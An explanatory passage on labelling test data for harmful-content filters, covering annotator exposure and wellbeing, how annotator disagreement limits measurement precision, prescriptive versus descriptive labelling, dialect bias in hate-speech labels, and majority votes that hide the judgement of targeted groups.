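Most of these tests depend on people who read or view harmful content to label it. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by American content moderators who said their work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Employers can limit daily exposure, let people decline certain topics and pay for psychological support. For the planned British tests, an expert group will also support researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

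Reducing annotators' exposure to harmful prompts can make labels less reliable. If five people each judge 1,000 harmful prompts, there are 5,000 exposures. A company could start with three people per prompt and ask two more only when they disagree. If the first three agree on 800 prompts, exposures fall to 3,400. But suppose 60% of all suitable annotators would call a certain prompt harmful. Three randomly chosen annotators would still all agree 28% of the time, and the company would then not notice that the prompt was disputed. Collecting a new holdout every year repeats the exposure.

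Disagreement among annotators limits how precisely a test can measure a classifier. For a prompt that 60% of annotators would call harmful, two panels of five would reach opposite majority decisions 43% of the time. If a tenth of the test prompts were like this and the rest were clear, a filter that perfectly matched one panel would agree with the other on about 96% of prompts. A difference of one percentage point between two good filters could then depend on who labelled the prompts. Röttger and colleagues avoided the problem in HateCheck by dropping disputed cases.

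Companies can treat disagreement between annotators as a mistake to correct or as information to keep. Röttger and colleagues called these the prescriptive and descriptive approaches. In the prescriptive approach, a written policy determines the right label, and annotators who disagree need clearer instructions. This suits a filter that enforces one policy, but it lets the people who wrote the policy decide what is harmful. In the descriptive approach, the test data includes every annotator's judgement, so a company can see whose view its filter follows, but it still has to decide whether to block each prompt.

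Annotation can introduce bias into test labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive when they were told about the dialect. If a holdout uses labels from annotators who were not told, a filter that wrongly flags such tweets will be scored as correct.

Majority votes can also hide the judgement of the people a post targets. Suppose the one disabled person on a panel of five considers a post about disability abusive and the other four do not. The reference label will be "harmless", and a filter that misses the post will count as correct. A company could have a second panel, made up of disabled people, label the slice of posts about disability and report recall against both sets of labels. The company would need to know which annotators are disabled,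 which is health data. Explicit consent can permit its use, but regulators often doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. An outside survey firm could recruit the panel and give the company only the panel's combined judgement on each post.
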